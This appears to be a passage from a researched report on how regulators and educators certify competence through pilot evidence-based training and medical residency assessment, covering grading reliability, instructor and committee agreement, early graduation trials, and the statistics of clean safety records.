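EBT starts with data on what goes wrong in flight. For the original study, which IATA published in 2014, 27 pilots read 3,045 accident and incident reports from 1962 to 2010. They marked which of 40 factors, such as crosswind, fatigue or engine failure, had contributed to each event. Two pilots read each report independently, and a separate team settled their disagreements. IATA combined the results with recordings from routine flights, observations from the cockpit and research on training. It analysed six generations of aircraft separately, because early turboprops and modern jets tend to have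 different kinds of accidents and incidents.

IATA's *Data Report for Evidence-Based Training Amendment (2021)* (2021) repeated the exercise with newer accidents and explains how the ranking works. Analysts estimate how often a given threat or error contributes to fatal accidents, to other accidents and to incidents. They multiply the first figure by 5, the second by 3 and the third by 1, and add up the results after scaling them. For the newest generation of jets, errors in flying the aircraft by hand have frequencies of 2.32, 11.59 and 7.53 per cent, which gives:

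(0.0232 × 5 × 5) + (0.1159 × 5 × 3) + (0.0753 × 5 × 1) ≈ 2.69

The 5 in each term only puts the frequencies on a five-point scale. Manual handling scored highest for these jets. Missed or wrong callouts (the short phrases pilots use to alert each other) scored 2.20, and failing to abandon a bad approach scored 1.27.

IATA's weights are a judgement, and changing them can change the ranking. Under the current weights, a fatal accident counts only five times as much as an incident, and the loss of outside visual references ranks well below deliberate breaches of procedure. If a fatal accident counted a hundred times as much as an incident and the other weights stayed the same, the loss of visual references would rank above deliberate breaches.

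Analysts considered 770 reports for the update but kept only 184, because many of the others lacked detail or described events in which the crew had done nothing relevant. IATA had little new data on turboprops, such as the one that crashed near Buffalo, and recommended no changes for them. For jets, the new evidence mostly confirmed the old priorities, but IATA recommended that pilots of the newest jets practise handling windshear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction, more often.

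A programme that tests competencies thus depends on a very large amount of accumulated exposure. The hours come from the whole industry rather than the pilot in the simulator, and examiners use them as a sample to decide what to test. A new kind of AI system would have no such record at first, so its examiners would have to guess more about how it fails.

### Nine competencies

ICAO defines a competency as a dimension of human performance that reliably predicts success in the job. That assumes the very thing one would want to test. In practice a competency is a heading with a list of observable behaviours under it, meaning things an instructor can see or hear a pilot do. ICAO's original framework for EBT had eight. European regulators added the application of knowledge, and IATA's list now has nine competencies and 73 behaviours:

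| Competency | One of its observable behaviours |
|---|---|
| Application of knowledge | Knows where to look up information |
| Application of procedures and compliance with regulations | Uses the right procedure in good time |
| Communication | Makes sure the other person has understood |
| Flight path management, automation | Notices when the autopilot changes mode |
| Flight path management, manual control | Flies accurately and smoothly by hand |
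| Leadership and teamwork | Steps in effectively when a colleague lets something slip |
| Problem solving and decision making | Adapts when no procedure exists |
| Situation awareness and management of information | Keeps track of the aircraft's energy and where it is heading |
| Workload management | Recovers from interruptions |

Only three or four of these competencies are about operating the aircraft. The old checks concentrated on handling the aircraft, managing the automation and following procedures, and an examiner could measure much of that in degrees and knots. The other competencies were added in response to accidents in which the crew had a flyable aircraft but failed to communicate, plan or notice what was happening.

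### From an unstable approach to a grade

An EBT programme has six modules over three years, each with three phases. In the evaluation phase, the crew flies a realistic scenario without coaching while the instructor checks every competency for weaknesses. In the second phase, manoeuvres training, the pilots practise specific skills, such as handling an engine failure on take-off, until they meet the standard. The last and longest phase, scenario-based training, puts the crew into situations that the instructor can adapt to the weaknesses found in the evaluation.

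EASA's *EBT Manual* (2024), guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency, includes a worked example about an unstable approach. Airlines set a height, often 1,000 feet, by which an aircraft on approach must be at the right speed, on the right path and ready to land. If it isn't, the crew must go around, which means climbing away and trying again. In the example, the aircraft is not stable at 1,000 feet, but the pilot doesn't go around until well below that height.

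During the session, the instructor only watches and makes short notes. Afterwards, she matches the notes to the list of behaviours. The pilot did not follow the airline's standard procedure or apply it in time, and he decided late to go around, but he did recognise the problem and correct it. In the debriefing, she then asks the crew what they were thinking, because the same late go-around could come from not knowing the rule, being distracted or hoping that the approach would still work out.

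She assigns a grade only at the end, on a scale from 1 (not competent) to 5 (exemplary). The late go-around considerably reduced the safety margin, so application of procedures cannot get a 4 or 5. It shouldn't get a 1 either, because the flight didn't end in an unsafe situation. EASA suggests that the grade will probably be 2, or at most 3 if the rest of the session went well. If the pilot had continued and landed, application of procedures would get a 1 unless retraining within the module fixed the problem, and none of his other competencies could get a 5. There is an exception for a crew that breaks the rule for a good reason, such as an uncontrolled fire on board.

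A low grade for procedures shows the instructor what to work on in the scenarios that follow. If the pilot still falls short at the end of the module, the airline should take them off normal flights until they have had more training and passed another assessment. When many pilots show the same weakness, the airline can change the training programme for everyone.

The order of the phases addresses one problem from the Colgan case, where the captain kept failing checks and then passing after extra coaching. EBT evaluates pilots before coaching them, so the result better reflects how they have been flying on ordinary days. EBT also makes borderline results more useful, since a grade of 2 is recorded even when the pilot doesn't fail. But someone at the airline has to look at several years of grades together.

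EASA's example also shows how much discretion instructors still have. EASA tells them to grade what happened instead of what might have happened, which keeps them from speculating but lets luck affect the grade. Two crews could make the same late decision, and one might meet a gust that makes its landing unsafe. EASA concedes that nobody can reduce the assessment to a formula, though its method has instructors assess how many of the relevant behaviours the pilot showed and how often.

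### Whether instructors agree

A grade that depends on which instructor gives it is poor evidence about the pilot. EASA's manual nicknames the common types of unreliable grader: the "butcher" grades too low, "Santa Claus" grades too high, the "lazy" instructor gives nearly everyone a 3, and the "crazy" one prefers 1s and 5s. It also warns that some instructors decide on a grade first and then look for behaviours to justify it.

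European airlines using EBT must therefore measure concordance, which is how far their instructors agree. The cleanest way is to have all the instructors grade the same video, then compare their grades with those that senior instructors have already agreed on. An airline can use grades from ordinary sessions only if it can adjust for differences between the sessions, because each instructor has seen different pilots do different things.

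Percentage agreement can overstate how consistently instructors grade. Airlines told EASA that most grades were 3s and 4s. Two instructors who each gave 3s and 4s at random, equally often, would agree half the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, one of the statistics EASA recommends, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If two instructors who give 3s and 4s equally often agree on 80 per cent of pilots, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

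Instructors can also agree closely on grades that are wrong. UK CAA's *GM2 ORO.FC.231(d)(2) Evidence-based training*, guidance from the British regulator, says an airline's instructors as a group may grade too leniently or too harshly. It suggests comparing their grades with the criteria of the traditional licence check, so the old numerical limits can still be used to tell whether the new grades have drifted.

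Being a good pilot doesn't make someone a good grader. *Assessment of IE Reliability* examined how instructors and evaluators graded pilots in the older American programme. These graders averaged more than 8,500 hours of commercial flying, but eleven had been grading for five months or less.

Airlines rarely publish their agreement figures, so outsiders can't easily judge how good the grades are. *EBT Review Reveals What Really Works in Pilot Training* (2025), from the aviation training publisher Halldale, reports a talk by Michael Varney, whose consultancy, Salient, advises airlines on EBT. He called the accuracy of instructors' observations a weak point, particularly for skills such as decision-making, and said that the numerical grades "don't tell us very much" compared with an account of what happened. That may be acceptable in teaching, but a licensing authority has to make a yes-or-no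 decision and needs grades that reliably reflect competence.

### Whether pilots fly more safely

Varney also gave some of the most favourable figures for EBT. At one airline, the share of pilots failing their checks fell from 3.4 to 0.4 per cent as soon as EBT began, and stayed low. At another, runway safety incidents fell by 65 to 70 per cent within three years. More than 90 per cent of pilots surveyed said EBT made them more confident and competent.

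The fall in failures is weak evidence that pilots got better. They can't have improved that much so quickly, so most of the immediate drop probably came from the change in how instructors assessed them. One of Varney's clients worried that the airline must be doing something wrong because nobody was failing any more. Varney replied that the purpose is for pilots to learn. That is reasonable, but it means the failure rate no longer measures how good they are.

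The runway figure is better evidence because it comes from real flights. The airline had targeted the causes of those incidents, and it may well have succeeded. But there was no comparison with similar airlines that kept the old training, and a consultant with 90 clients will naturally talk about the successes. The result is better evidence for training people on a problem the airline has already noticed than for the nine competencies.

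Nobody has shown that EBT reduces accidents, and it would be very hard to do because fatal accidents are so rare. According to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*, the five-year average is now one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, down from one per 3.5 million a decade ago. At that rate, an airline making half a million flights a year would expect a fatal accident about once in eleven years. The worldwide rate fell as EBT spread, but aircraft, procedures and the handling of safety data were also changing.

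The lack of proof matters when an airline wants to reduce training. *Get more from your EBT programme*, from the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, notes that airlines using EBT may do so if they can demonstrate an equivalent level of safety. Accidents are too rare to demonstrate this, so an airline would have to rely on incidents, flight recordings or the grades themselves.

### The American programme

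The United States has had its own version of competency-based training, the Advanced Qualification Program (AQP), for more than thirty years. AQP is a voluntary alternative to the FAA's standard training rules, and about 90 per cent of US airline pilots train under it. Doug Farrow, who ran the programme at the FAA for ten years, and KD VanDrie, who managed it at US Airways, compare it with competency-based training and assessment (CBTA) and evidence-based training (EBT) in Halldale's *Clearing the Confusion About AQP, CBTA, & EBT*.

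EBT groups behaviour under a few broad headings, whereas AQP breaks each flying task into its component knowledge, skills and attitudes, of which there are hundreds. If four tasks require the same components, the airline needs to teach only one of them. Unlike EBT, AQP also covers a pilot's initial airline training. In each cycle of recurrent training, airlines send the FAA more than 50 anonymous grades per pilot.

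Some AQP sessions open with "first look" manoeuvres, which pilots fly without prior briefing or practice. Airlines use these mainly to find out which skills fade between sessions. The final evaluation comes after the training. Farrow and VanDrie find it odd that EBT puts its main test at the start, and say it is very unusual for a course to have a pre-test and no post-test. EASA does require pilots to meet the standard by the end of a module, but it leaves the form of any final assessment largely to the airline.

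AQP's former managers write that no airline in the programme had a death attributed to pilot error for more than 15 years, and they think EBT should have to match that record before American airlines switch to it. The pilots' union credits the 1,500-hour rule for the safe flying over roughly the same years. AQP and the rule can't both deserve most of the credit, and nobody has a comparison group that would show how much each contributed.

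### Do broad competencies carry over to new situations?

The most ambitious argument for evidence-based training (EBT) is that a pilot who has mastered a small set of competencies can handle emergencies that nobody foresaw. If this is true, competency tests would address the main argument for licensing by accumulated exposure.

Performance in one scenario may not predict performance in another. In the early 1990s, members of an airline industry committee developing the scenario tests for AQP were surprised to see crews manage their workload well in one scenario and badly in the next. Farrow and VanDrie conclude that technical skills probably carry over between situations better than skills such as communication and decision-making do. A score of 4 for workload management may therefore mostly reflect how a pilot managed that particular flight. Examiners in medicine found the same problem in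 bedside assessments.

If so, better agreement between instructors won't solve the problem. They could all agree that a pilot did well in one scenario and still be wrong about how the pilot would do in another. EBT helps somewhat by combining six modules over three years, but six modules are few for judging nine broad abilities.

Others object that nobody has properly validated the list. The United States and IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, told ICAO's Assembly that industry groups had chosen the competencies by consensus. They saw value in the idea but wanted a validated framework and reliable agreement between instructors. Farrow and VanDrie add that a list this short could limit EBT's effectiveness. They say other professions' lists are usually longer, and point to a well-known set with 14 competencies for evaluators and 18 for instructors.

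Supporters can answer that instructors grade specific behaviours, which the headings only organise, and that airlines may adapt the list. But neither reply shows that a high grade under one of the headings predicts how a pilot performs outside the simulator. Researchers would have to compare pilots' grades with their performance on ordinary flights, much as Birkmeyer's group compared ratings of surgeons' videos with their patients' outcomes. Airlines hold both kinds of data, though pilots' unions understandably want limits on who can link them.

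EBT includes a manoeuvres phase, which works much like the traditional training, partly so that pilots don't lose rare but vital skills once they stop repeating the old list of manoeuvres. ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services — Training* (2020) also has a separate chapter on preventing and recovering from upsets, including stalls, so this training doesn't depend on how highly stalls rank among training topics. The designers of EBT evidently didn't trust broad competencies to cover everything, and pilots must still practise the specific manoeuvre for recovering from a stall, the emergency that killed the people on the Colgan flight.

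### Adoption in Europe and the 2028 requirements

Europe introduced evidence-based training (EBT) in two steps. From 2016, airlines could use a mixed version, in which pilots train under the new method but still have to pass the traditional check, which sets limits on speed and heading. In December 2020, the European Commission adopted rules for a full version, in which completed EBT modules count towards renewing a pilot's rating and the airline's own competency standard replaces the old limits. The airline therefore does much of the regulator's work, which is one reason EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, is so concerned with how instructors grade. EBT remains optional. Regulators elsewhere, including in the United Arab Emirates, also accept it in place of the older recurrent checks.

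ICAO is extending competency-based training to other licences and jobs, such as air traffic control. In Halldale's *Competency-Based Training Faces New Demands As Its Scope Expands*, Yann Renier, IATA's head of training and licensing, says requirements due to take effect in 2028 will make course designers show that they can design a competency-based programme. Training organisations will also have to collect and analyse data on instructor agreement more rigorously. Renier complains that many organisations think they have adopted the method when they have only scored trainees against a list of competencies. These new requirements on assessment quality come more than twenty years after ICAO first approved a competency-based licence.

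### The hours that remain

Hour minimums still apply. A co-pilot who joins an airline with 240 hours needs 1,500 for the airline transport licence, which international standards require to captain a large airliner. Outside the United States, pilots usually gain that experience in an airline cockpit beside a captain.

Pilots must also still meet rules on recent practice. Under the European system, an EBT module is valid for 12 months, and a pilot must complete at least two within the validity period of the rating to renew it. International rules also require pilots, however good their grades, to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days before carrying passengers, which can be done in an approved simulator. These minimums are easier to defend than a large lifetime total.

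## How medical residencies decide that a doctor may work unsupervised

Hospitals have a harder decision to make than airlines, which mostly assess pilots who already have a licence and have new co-pilots fly beside a captain. When a doctor finishes residency, she begins treating patients with nobody checking her decisions. For most of the twentieth century, doctors reached that point by completing a fixed number of years of training and passing an examination. Over roughly the past 25 years, educators in several countries have tried to base the decision on what doctors have shown they can do, though they have changed how hospitals assess residents far more than how long residents train.

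### From fixed years to stated outcomes

*Competence By Design* (Frank, Karpinski and colleagues, 2024) describes how Canadian specialists used to train. A trainee worked through 13 four-week blocks a year, usually for four to six years. At the end of each block, a single supervisor typically filled in a form reviewing the month. Supervisors seldom watched trainees at work, and programmes sometimes promoted trainees despite evidence that they weren't ready. Certification as a specialist depended on a large examination at the end.

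In the United States, ACGME approved six general competencies in 1999. Programmes had always tried to teach two of them, medical knowledge and patient care. The other four are professionalism, communication, learning from one's own practice, and working within the wider health system. ACGME launched a project on training outcomes in 2001, and in 2013 it began introducing the Milestones, which are written descriptions of progress in each competency.

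*Racial and Ethnic Differences in Internal Medicine Residency Assessments* explains how the scale works for internists. The six competencies divide into 22 narrower ones, each with five levels. A resident can also fall between two levels, which makes nine possible scores. In each programme, a committee proposes the ratings and the programme director makes the final decision. The programme reports the ratings to ACGME twice a year.

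The Milestones did not change the length of training. A programme can keep a struggling resident longer, but one who is ready early normally stays until the standard date. ACGME says that shortening training is not the main aim, and that programmes can apply most of the method within a fixed period.

Canada went further with a national reform called Competence by Design, which replaced the years of training with four stages. A trainee moves to the next stage only when a committee recommends it. The certifying examination now comes at the end of the third stage, which leaves the fourth for learning to work independently. A trainee who has shown everything required can in principle finish early, but Frank and colleagues report that the great majority finish at about the usual time, and they call the system a hybrid. Under its published procedures, the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons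 of Canada, which certifies specialists, allows a faster route only "on an exceptional basis".

### Entrustable professional activities

A supervisor can't tell from a high score for communication whether a resident can handle tonight's admissions alone. Olle ten Cate, a Dutch professor of medical education, proposed organising assessment around pieces of work instead. Each piece, called an entrustable professional activity, is a task that a supervisor can hand over once the trainee has shown she can do it, and it usually draws on several competencies at once. In Frank and colleagues' examples from Canadian urology and surgery, a new resident might admit patients to the ward, and one near the end of training might organise and carry out a day's list of operations.

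Supervisors rate how much supervision the trainee needs. Ear, nose and throat surgeons in Taiwan use a five-level national scale, which Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency*, describe along with the level that the specialty expects in each year. For patients with airway problems, such as a swollen throat that makes it hard to breathe, the expectations are:

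| Level | What the resident does | Expected in specialty training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watches without taking part | Before the first year |
| 2 | Does the work under direct supervision | First year |
| 3 | Does the work with a supervisor ready to help if needed | Second and third years |
| 4 | Works independently | Fourth year |
| 5 | Supervises junior doctors | Fifth year |

A decision that a resident has reached level 4 is much like a small licence, granting a specific degree of independence for one task only. A fixed graduation date gives permission for every task at once, even though residents become ready for different tasks at different times. A fourth-year resident who manages airway patients independently is still expected to need a supervisor on call for facial plastic surgery, where level 4 comes a year later.

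The scale suits supervisors because they already decide every day how closely to watch each resident, but their ratings reflect their own caution as well as the resident's ability. *Learning Analytics of a National Entrustable Professional Activities Platform* acknowledges that committees' decisions depend partly on local habits of supervision. A good resident may therefore take longer to reach level 4 at a hospital with cautious supervisors.

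### From one patient to a decision

Suppose a second-year resident in Taiwan sees a man in the emergency department whose throat is closing up. A senior doctor watches her examine him and prepare to secure his airway, and has to prompt her to call an anaesthetist. Afterwards he rates her a 2 on the national assessment website and comments on the late call. She adds her own reflections. A month later another doctor sees her deal with a similar patient on the ward without help, and rates her a 3.

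The entries build up slowly. Chen and colleagues collected 45,526 entries on 466 residents over almost four years. Half the residents had at least 87 entries, but these were spread over 11 activities. Airway problems accounted for 3,693 entries, an average of about eight per resident.

A competency committee of senior doctors who teach in the programme then reviews the record. According to McMaster University's *Technical Guide 3* (2022), Canadian committees decide whether a resident has achieved a particular activity and whether she is ready for the next stage of training. *Competence Committees* (2020), the University of British Columbia's guide for residents, says the committee may also look at written comments, examinations, logbooks and simulation sessions.

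Before letting the resident manage airway patients on her own, a committee would want to know whether her recent ratings had reached 4, whether several different doctors had given them, and whether any of the cases were difficult. If all eight observations came from quiet afternoons on the ward, it might ask for more in the emergency department. If they were varied and the comments raised no worries, it could let her work with these patients unsupervised. Canadian committees must record the reasons for their decisions.

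The doctor who watched her did not have to make that decision. Medical educators hope this lets supervisors rate more honestly, since a single low rating does little harm and nobody has to fail a colleague on the spot.

### How many observations are enough

Chen and colleagues used their data to estimate how much of the variation in residents' ratings came from the residents themselves. Differences between residents accounted for 26.9 per cent. Differences in how strict supervisors were overall accounted for 10.8 per cent, and supervisors being stricter or more lenient with particular residents accounted for another 10.4 per cent. The largest share, 40.1 per cent, came from differences between individual encounters, such as the patient and the resident's form that day, together with measurement error. The task and the workplace explained most of the rest.

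The researchers' main measure, called Phi, is the share of the variation in average ratings that comes from the residents themselves:

Phi = resident variance / (resident variance + error variance)

For a single observation, Phi is 26.9 / 100, or about 0.27, so one rating says little about the resident. Averaging reduces the error, but each part shrinks only when its own source is sampled more often. The 40.1 is divided by the number of observations, and the 21.2 that comes from supervisors is divided by the number of supervisors. With 30 observations by six supervisors, covering six activities in four workplaces, the error falls to about 6.6:

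21.2/6 + 40.1/30 + 1.7 (task and workplace) ≈ 6.6

Phi is then 26.9 / (26.9 + 6.6), or 0.80, which researchers often treat as good enough for important decisions. The gains shrink after that:

| Observations | Supervisors | Activities | Workplaces | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0.76 |
| 30 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 10 | 11 | 5 | 0.88 |

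By the same arithmetic, a large number of observations can still be weak evidence. If one supervisor does all the rating, the 21.2 does not shrink, and Phi cannot rise above 0.56 however many cases he watches. Ten cases shared among three supervisors are better evidence than a thousand watched by one. About 88 per cent of the Taiwanese residents had at least 30 observations, but only 71 per cent had 30 that were spread widely enough to meet the researchers' criteria.

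These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The residents ranged from beginners to people about to finish, so part of the difference between them is seniority, and telling two final-year residents apart would be harder. Phi also describes general readiness across the specialty, so eight observations of airway management can't support nearly as firm a conclusion about that skill. Raters can also be consistent but wrong about which residents are safe.

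The number of ratings needed seems to be of the same order of magnitude elsewhere. *Programmatic assessment and competency development in postgraduate medical education*, a systematic review, covers an American study of 142 internal medicine residents whose researchers recommended at least 15 ratings per resident for reliability above 0.70 and at least 25 for reliability above 0.80.

Competency assessment still depends on accumulated exposure. A committee infers competence from a sample of cases and needs a minimum number of them, just as an hours rule requires a minimum number of hours. But somebody watches and grades each case, and a good programme chooses the cases for variety. The necessary sample is surprisingly small, though thirty cases are not enough to train a surgeon. The observed cases are spread among thousands of hours of ordinary work, in which the resident acquires the skill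 being assessed.

### Whether committees reach the same decision

A fair process should give a resident roughly the same result whichever committee reads her file. The limited evidence on this is not very encouraging. ACGME's *CCCs* (2022), a bibliography of research on the committees, includes an experiment by Lloyd and colleagues in which mock committees from three psychiatry programmes rated the same two residents, one second-year and one third-year, from a year of assessments. Agreement between the committees was low, though it improved when they had more evaluations to read. Because the experiment used only two residents' files, it can't show how often real committees would disagree.

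*Shared Mental Models Among Clinical Competency Committees* (Schwartz, Balmer and colleagues, 2020) describes a larger test. Two outside committees rated 48 first-year paediatric residents at four programmes from their records, without knowing who the residents were. The residents' own committees had given higher ratings than the outside committees on the Milestones and on one of the two professional activities. The researchers suspect that committee members draw on personal knowledge that nobody has written down.

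A doctor who has worked nights with a resident for a year knows things about him that a form can't record, and that knowledge may be accurate. But she may also like him or want to avoid an argument, and an outsider can't tell which of these led to her decision. A regulator checking such a decision later would have only the written record, and the outside committees reached a less favourable view from that record.

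In interviews summarised in the ACGME bibliography, committee members from four programmes said that when they had no data on a resident, they assumed average performance. *Reimagining the Clinical Competency Committee to Enhance Education* (Goldhamer, Martinez-Lage and colleagues, 2022) says that many committees spend most of their time on the few residents who are struggling, and that some give a resident the same score on every competency. When committees focus on struggling residents, a quiet resident whom nobody has watched closely can graduate because no one complained. The paper recommends that committees use explicit criteria to establish that each resident is ready, rather than infer it from the absence of problems.

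The standard can also change over time. In emergency medicine, radiology and urology, committees' average ratings of first-year residents fell on 32 of 56 competencies between 2013 and 2016, while examination scores stayed about the same. The researchers think committees became more willing to give low ratings as they got used to the system. That is probably an improvement, but it means a 3 from 2013 does not mean the same as a 3 from 2016.

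### Whether good ratings predict good care

Several groups have compared residents' final ratings with their later patients' outcomes. *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings* (Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2024) found that surgeons' Milestone ratings near the end of training were associated with their patients' complication rates early in practice. Airlines' grading systems lack this kind of evidence.

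Milestone ratings have not predicted later performance in every study. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* cites a study by Kendrick and colleagues that found no association between general surgeons' combined Milestone ratings six months before graduation and later complications. The paper's own results were more positive, but they concern bedside manner more than clinical skill. Primary care doctors with better ratings for professionalism and communication got better scores from patients on how they behaved and communicated in their first year of practice.

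Residency ratings have a similar but weaker link to later patient complaints. *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice* followed 9,340 doctors. Those in the group with the lowest ratings for professionalism and communication were 1.20 times as likely as others to be in the highest category for patient complaints. A difference that small can help a programme decide whom to coach, but it would be a poor reason to refuse someone a licence.

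Weak associations are partly to be expected. Programmes extend the training of the residents they are most worried about, or remove them, so researchers can follow only doctors who were judged good enough. Fewer than one in ten doctors in the complaints study had the lowest ratings. Research on licensing examinations has the same problem. Still, these results do not support a committee's relying on Milestones to decide who may work alone, at least for clinical safety.

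A family medicine programme at the University of Alberta kept its formal end-of-rotation assessments but made observation and feedback during each rotation much more regular. *Association of a Competency-Based Assessment System* (Ross, Binczyk and colleagues, 2018) compared 163 residents from before the change with 295 from after it. The share of residents with at least one flag, meaning a rating of below-average competence or a note of unprofessional behaviour in a formal assessment, fell from about half to about a quarter. The share with flags from three or more rotations fell from 15.3 to 1.7 per cent. Residents' files were also more likely to show that someone had discussed the problem with them.

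Ross and colleagues conclude that the new system was better at identifying residents in difficulty, even though it flagged fewer of them. They attribute the drop to supervisors noticing problems during a rotation and dealing with them before the formal assessment, which fits the better records of discussions. They acknowledge that the programme had also become more competitive, so the later residents may have been stronger from the start. Supervisors may also have become reluctant to flag people they were coaching. The same uncertainty applies to the airline whose failure rate dropped as soon as it adopted evidence-based training. In both cases, only a separate measure of performance could show which explanation is right.

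### Letting residents finish early

If competence is what counts, residents should be able to finish training when they are ready. The Netherlands accepts this principle. *Time variability in medical training* (ten Cate, 2025) reports that Dutch law dropped strict durations for specialist training in 2014, and that programmes introduced entrustable activities to make use of the freedom. Training became about three months shorter on average, a modest change for a programme that lasts several years. Residencies there still have a nominal length, and the programme director decides how to apply it.

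The main American experiment is Promotion in Place. A resident whom the committee judges competent graduates early and becomes an attending physician, a fully qualified hospital doctor who takes final responsibility for patients. She stays at the hospital that trained her until her original graduation date. The designers call this period "sheltered independence" because she works without supervision but among people who know her and can help her.

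*Promotion in Place* (2024) reports that a group of Boston hospitals, now called Mass General Brigham, offered the model to its 46 residency programmes. Ten were interested, but seven withdrew for reasons that included a change of director, uncertainty about how residents would react, and the COVID-19 pandemic. The remaining three asked their specialty boards, which certify doctors, for an exemption from the required training time, and only one received it.

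That programme was the pathology residency at Massachusetts General Hospital. *Implementing the Promotion in Place Model of Competency-Based Time-Variable Graduate Medical Education* (Martinez-Lage, Goldhamer and colleagues, 2025) describes its first four years. To qualify, a final-year resident needed Milestone ratings of about level 3 or above with no gaps, a score in at least the 30th percentile on a national practice examination, and the agreement of the whole committee. Before the launch, the committee held two simulated meetings to test the criteria and practise making the decisions.

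Of 30 residents, 24 qualified. Seven turned down the offer because of their career plans or a preference for completing the normal programme. Of the 17 who accepted, four took a leave of absence instead and two ran into delays with licences or visas. The other eleven worked as attendings for 5 to 24 weeks, with a median of nine. They worked only in areas where they had trained, usually with a lighter caseload, and senior doctors monitored them as they would any new colleague.

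All 30 residents passed their board examinations at the first attempt, and nobody filed a patient safety report about any of them. This is reassuring but weak evidence that the early graduates were safe, because the residents who did not qualify had no reports either. Eleven doctors working for a few weeks each would probably produce no reports even if they were somewhat less careful than their colleagues. Because of paperwork delays, participants in the first two years were still supervised, so fewer than eleven worked alone. The study does show that most residents in a strong programme can meet explicit criteria some weeks or months early, and that a hospital can arrange the transition.

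A larger trial has now begun in general surgery. The surgeons' specialty board invited programmes to apply in spring 2026, according to Smith's article for the American Medical Association, *“Promotion in Place” could be the biggest change to GME in years*. The organisers expect at least 30 programmes to be able to graduate residents early by January 2028. An obstetrics and gynaecology programme in Michigan joined a separate pilot in 2024. John Andrews, who oversees this work at the association, says the surgery project "hinges on our ability to trust our assessments".

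Surgery should be a more revealing test. Complications are common enough to count, and in the earlier national study, supervisors' ratings of surgical residents varied a good deal even in the last weeks of training. If the trial follows early graduates into practice and compares them with surgeons who trained for the full time, it could provide much of the evidence that the pathology study couldn't.

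Even the boldest programmes, however, have shortened the standard training without giving up minimums. Residents in the trial must still meet every usual requirement except the time, including minimum numbers of operations, so the trial will not test whether competence can replace all counted experience. The pathology exemption allowed residents to graduate at most a year early, and those who went on to an accredited fellowship, a further period of specialised training, still had to complete twelve months of it.

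### Workload, pay and the value of extra time

Watching residents takes time that doctors would otherwise spend on patients. When Canadian programmes in one specialty adopted the new system, each trainee went from fewer than 20 assessments a year to between 90 and 230. *Implementation of Competency-Based Medical Education in a Family Medicine Residency* (Patel, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluations also rose at Ohio State University, from 646 to 1,173 in a year. The programme wanted one direct observation per resident per week and got roughly half that. A few doctors completed most of the evaluations, often after a reminder, and the researchers doubt that those doctors can keep it up.

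The Taiwanese results suggest that requiring so many observations is wasteful as well as burdensome, because a record that depends on a few keen supervisors stays unreliable even as it grows. Raising the number of observations from 40 to 100 adds only about 0.04 to Phi, the reliability coefficient. Programmes could therefore ask for fewer observations and take more care over who makes them.

Other critics think that assessing separate activities and milestones doesn't show whether a resident can do the whole job. A resident might pass every item and still be unable to cope with four sick patients at once in a crowded emergency department. Defenders answer that each activity is itself a whole piece of work, and that committees read comments and examination results alongside the scores. This is a fair reply, but the more a committee relies on an overall impression, the harder it is for outsiders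 to check its decision, as the paediatric comparison showed.

The objections to early graduation are more practical. In *A Perspective on Promotion in Place and Competency-Based, Time-Variable Graduate Medical Education*, Rose and Long, both anaesthesiologists at the Mayo Clinic, point out that the hospital can bill for an early graduate's work at the full rate while paying her as a resident. This would give a hospital short of money or staff a reason to declare its residents competent. They also worry that government insurers would refuse to fund someone's training while paying for her services as a qualified doctor, and that losing senior residents would leave gaps in the night rota and in the teaching of junior ones.

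The Boston programme kept pay the same at the trainees' request, to avoid ill feeling between those who graduated early and those who did not. Participants also kept some of their old duties, such as senior on-call shifts. These arrangements deal with the rota and the ill feeling but not with the conflict of interest, which would be a problem in any licensing system where the assessor profits when a candidate passes. An outside committee reading anonymous files could help, but it would lack the local doctors' knowledge of the trainees.

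Some of the staffing trouble comes from the American calendar, in which nearly all residents start and finish in the summer. Dutch residents can start at any time of year, and when one finishes, another takes their place. Ten Cate writes that Dutch educators would barely understand being asked how they manage this.

Rose and Long's most interesting objection is that graduating early may limit how much a resident learns. They imagine two orthopaedic residents who meet the standard after four years of a five-year programme. One graduates early and does mostly routine operations on her own, while the other spends the fifth year on complex operations, taught by experienced surgeons. He may well end up the better surgeon. An assessment that she has reached the required level doesn't measure how much more she could have learnt, so extra exposure can be valuable as practice even when it is no longer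 needed as evidence. Supporters would say that working alone with mentors nearby also teaches, particularly judgement, but nobody has compared the two.

Reformers can't yet show that competency-based programmes produce better doctors. Frank and colleagues present the Canadian reform, with almost 1,000 programmes taking part, as proof that a whole country can adopt the method. That answers critics who thought it impractical, but it doesn't show whether patients benefit. Fixed-length training is no better supported, since nobody chose three years for internists or five for surgeons by measuring when they became safe to work unsupervised.

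Ten Cate thinks the debate has focused too much on finishing early. He points to a study of obstetricians in New York and Florida, in which the quarter of new graduates with the highest complication rates improved substantially in the years after training. He suggests that two more years under supervision might have prevented some of those complications. Part of the improvement may be due to chance, because a doctor who was unlucky in her first year will look better later without learning anything. Even so, a standard based on competence should hold some people back. In the Boston pathology programme, 11 residents graduated early in four years and none stayed longer than the standard time.

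## How much a record without failures can prove

The pathologists who graduated early in Boston had a clean but short safety record. If an authority treats exposure as a sample, the length of the clean record it needs depends mainly on how rare a failure it wants to rule out. A few hundred cases are enough for a mistake that happens once in a hundred cases, but fatal car crashes are so rare that ruling them out takes hundreds of millions of miles.

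### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at random, with the same small probability r on every case. It gets through one case with probability 1 − r, and through n cases in a row with probability (1 − r)^n, which is very close to e^(−rn). The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean record becomes. Statisticians usually set the limit at the rate that would give a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

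e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n

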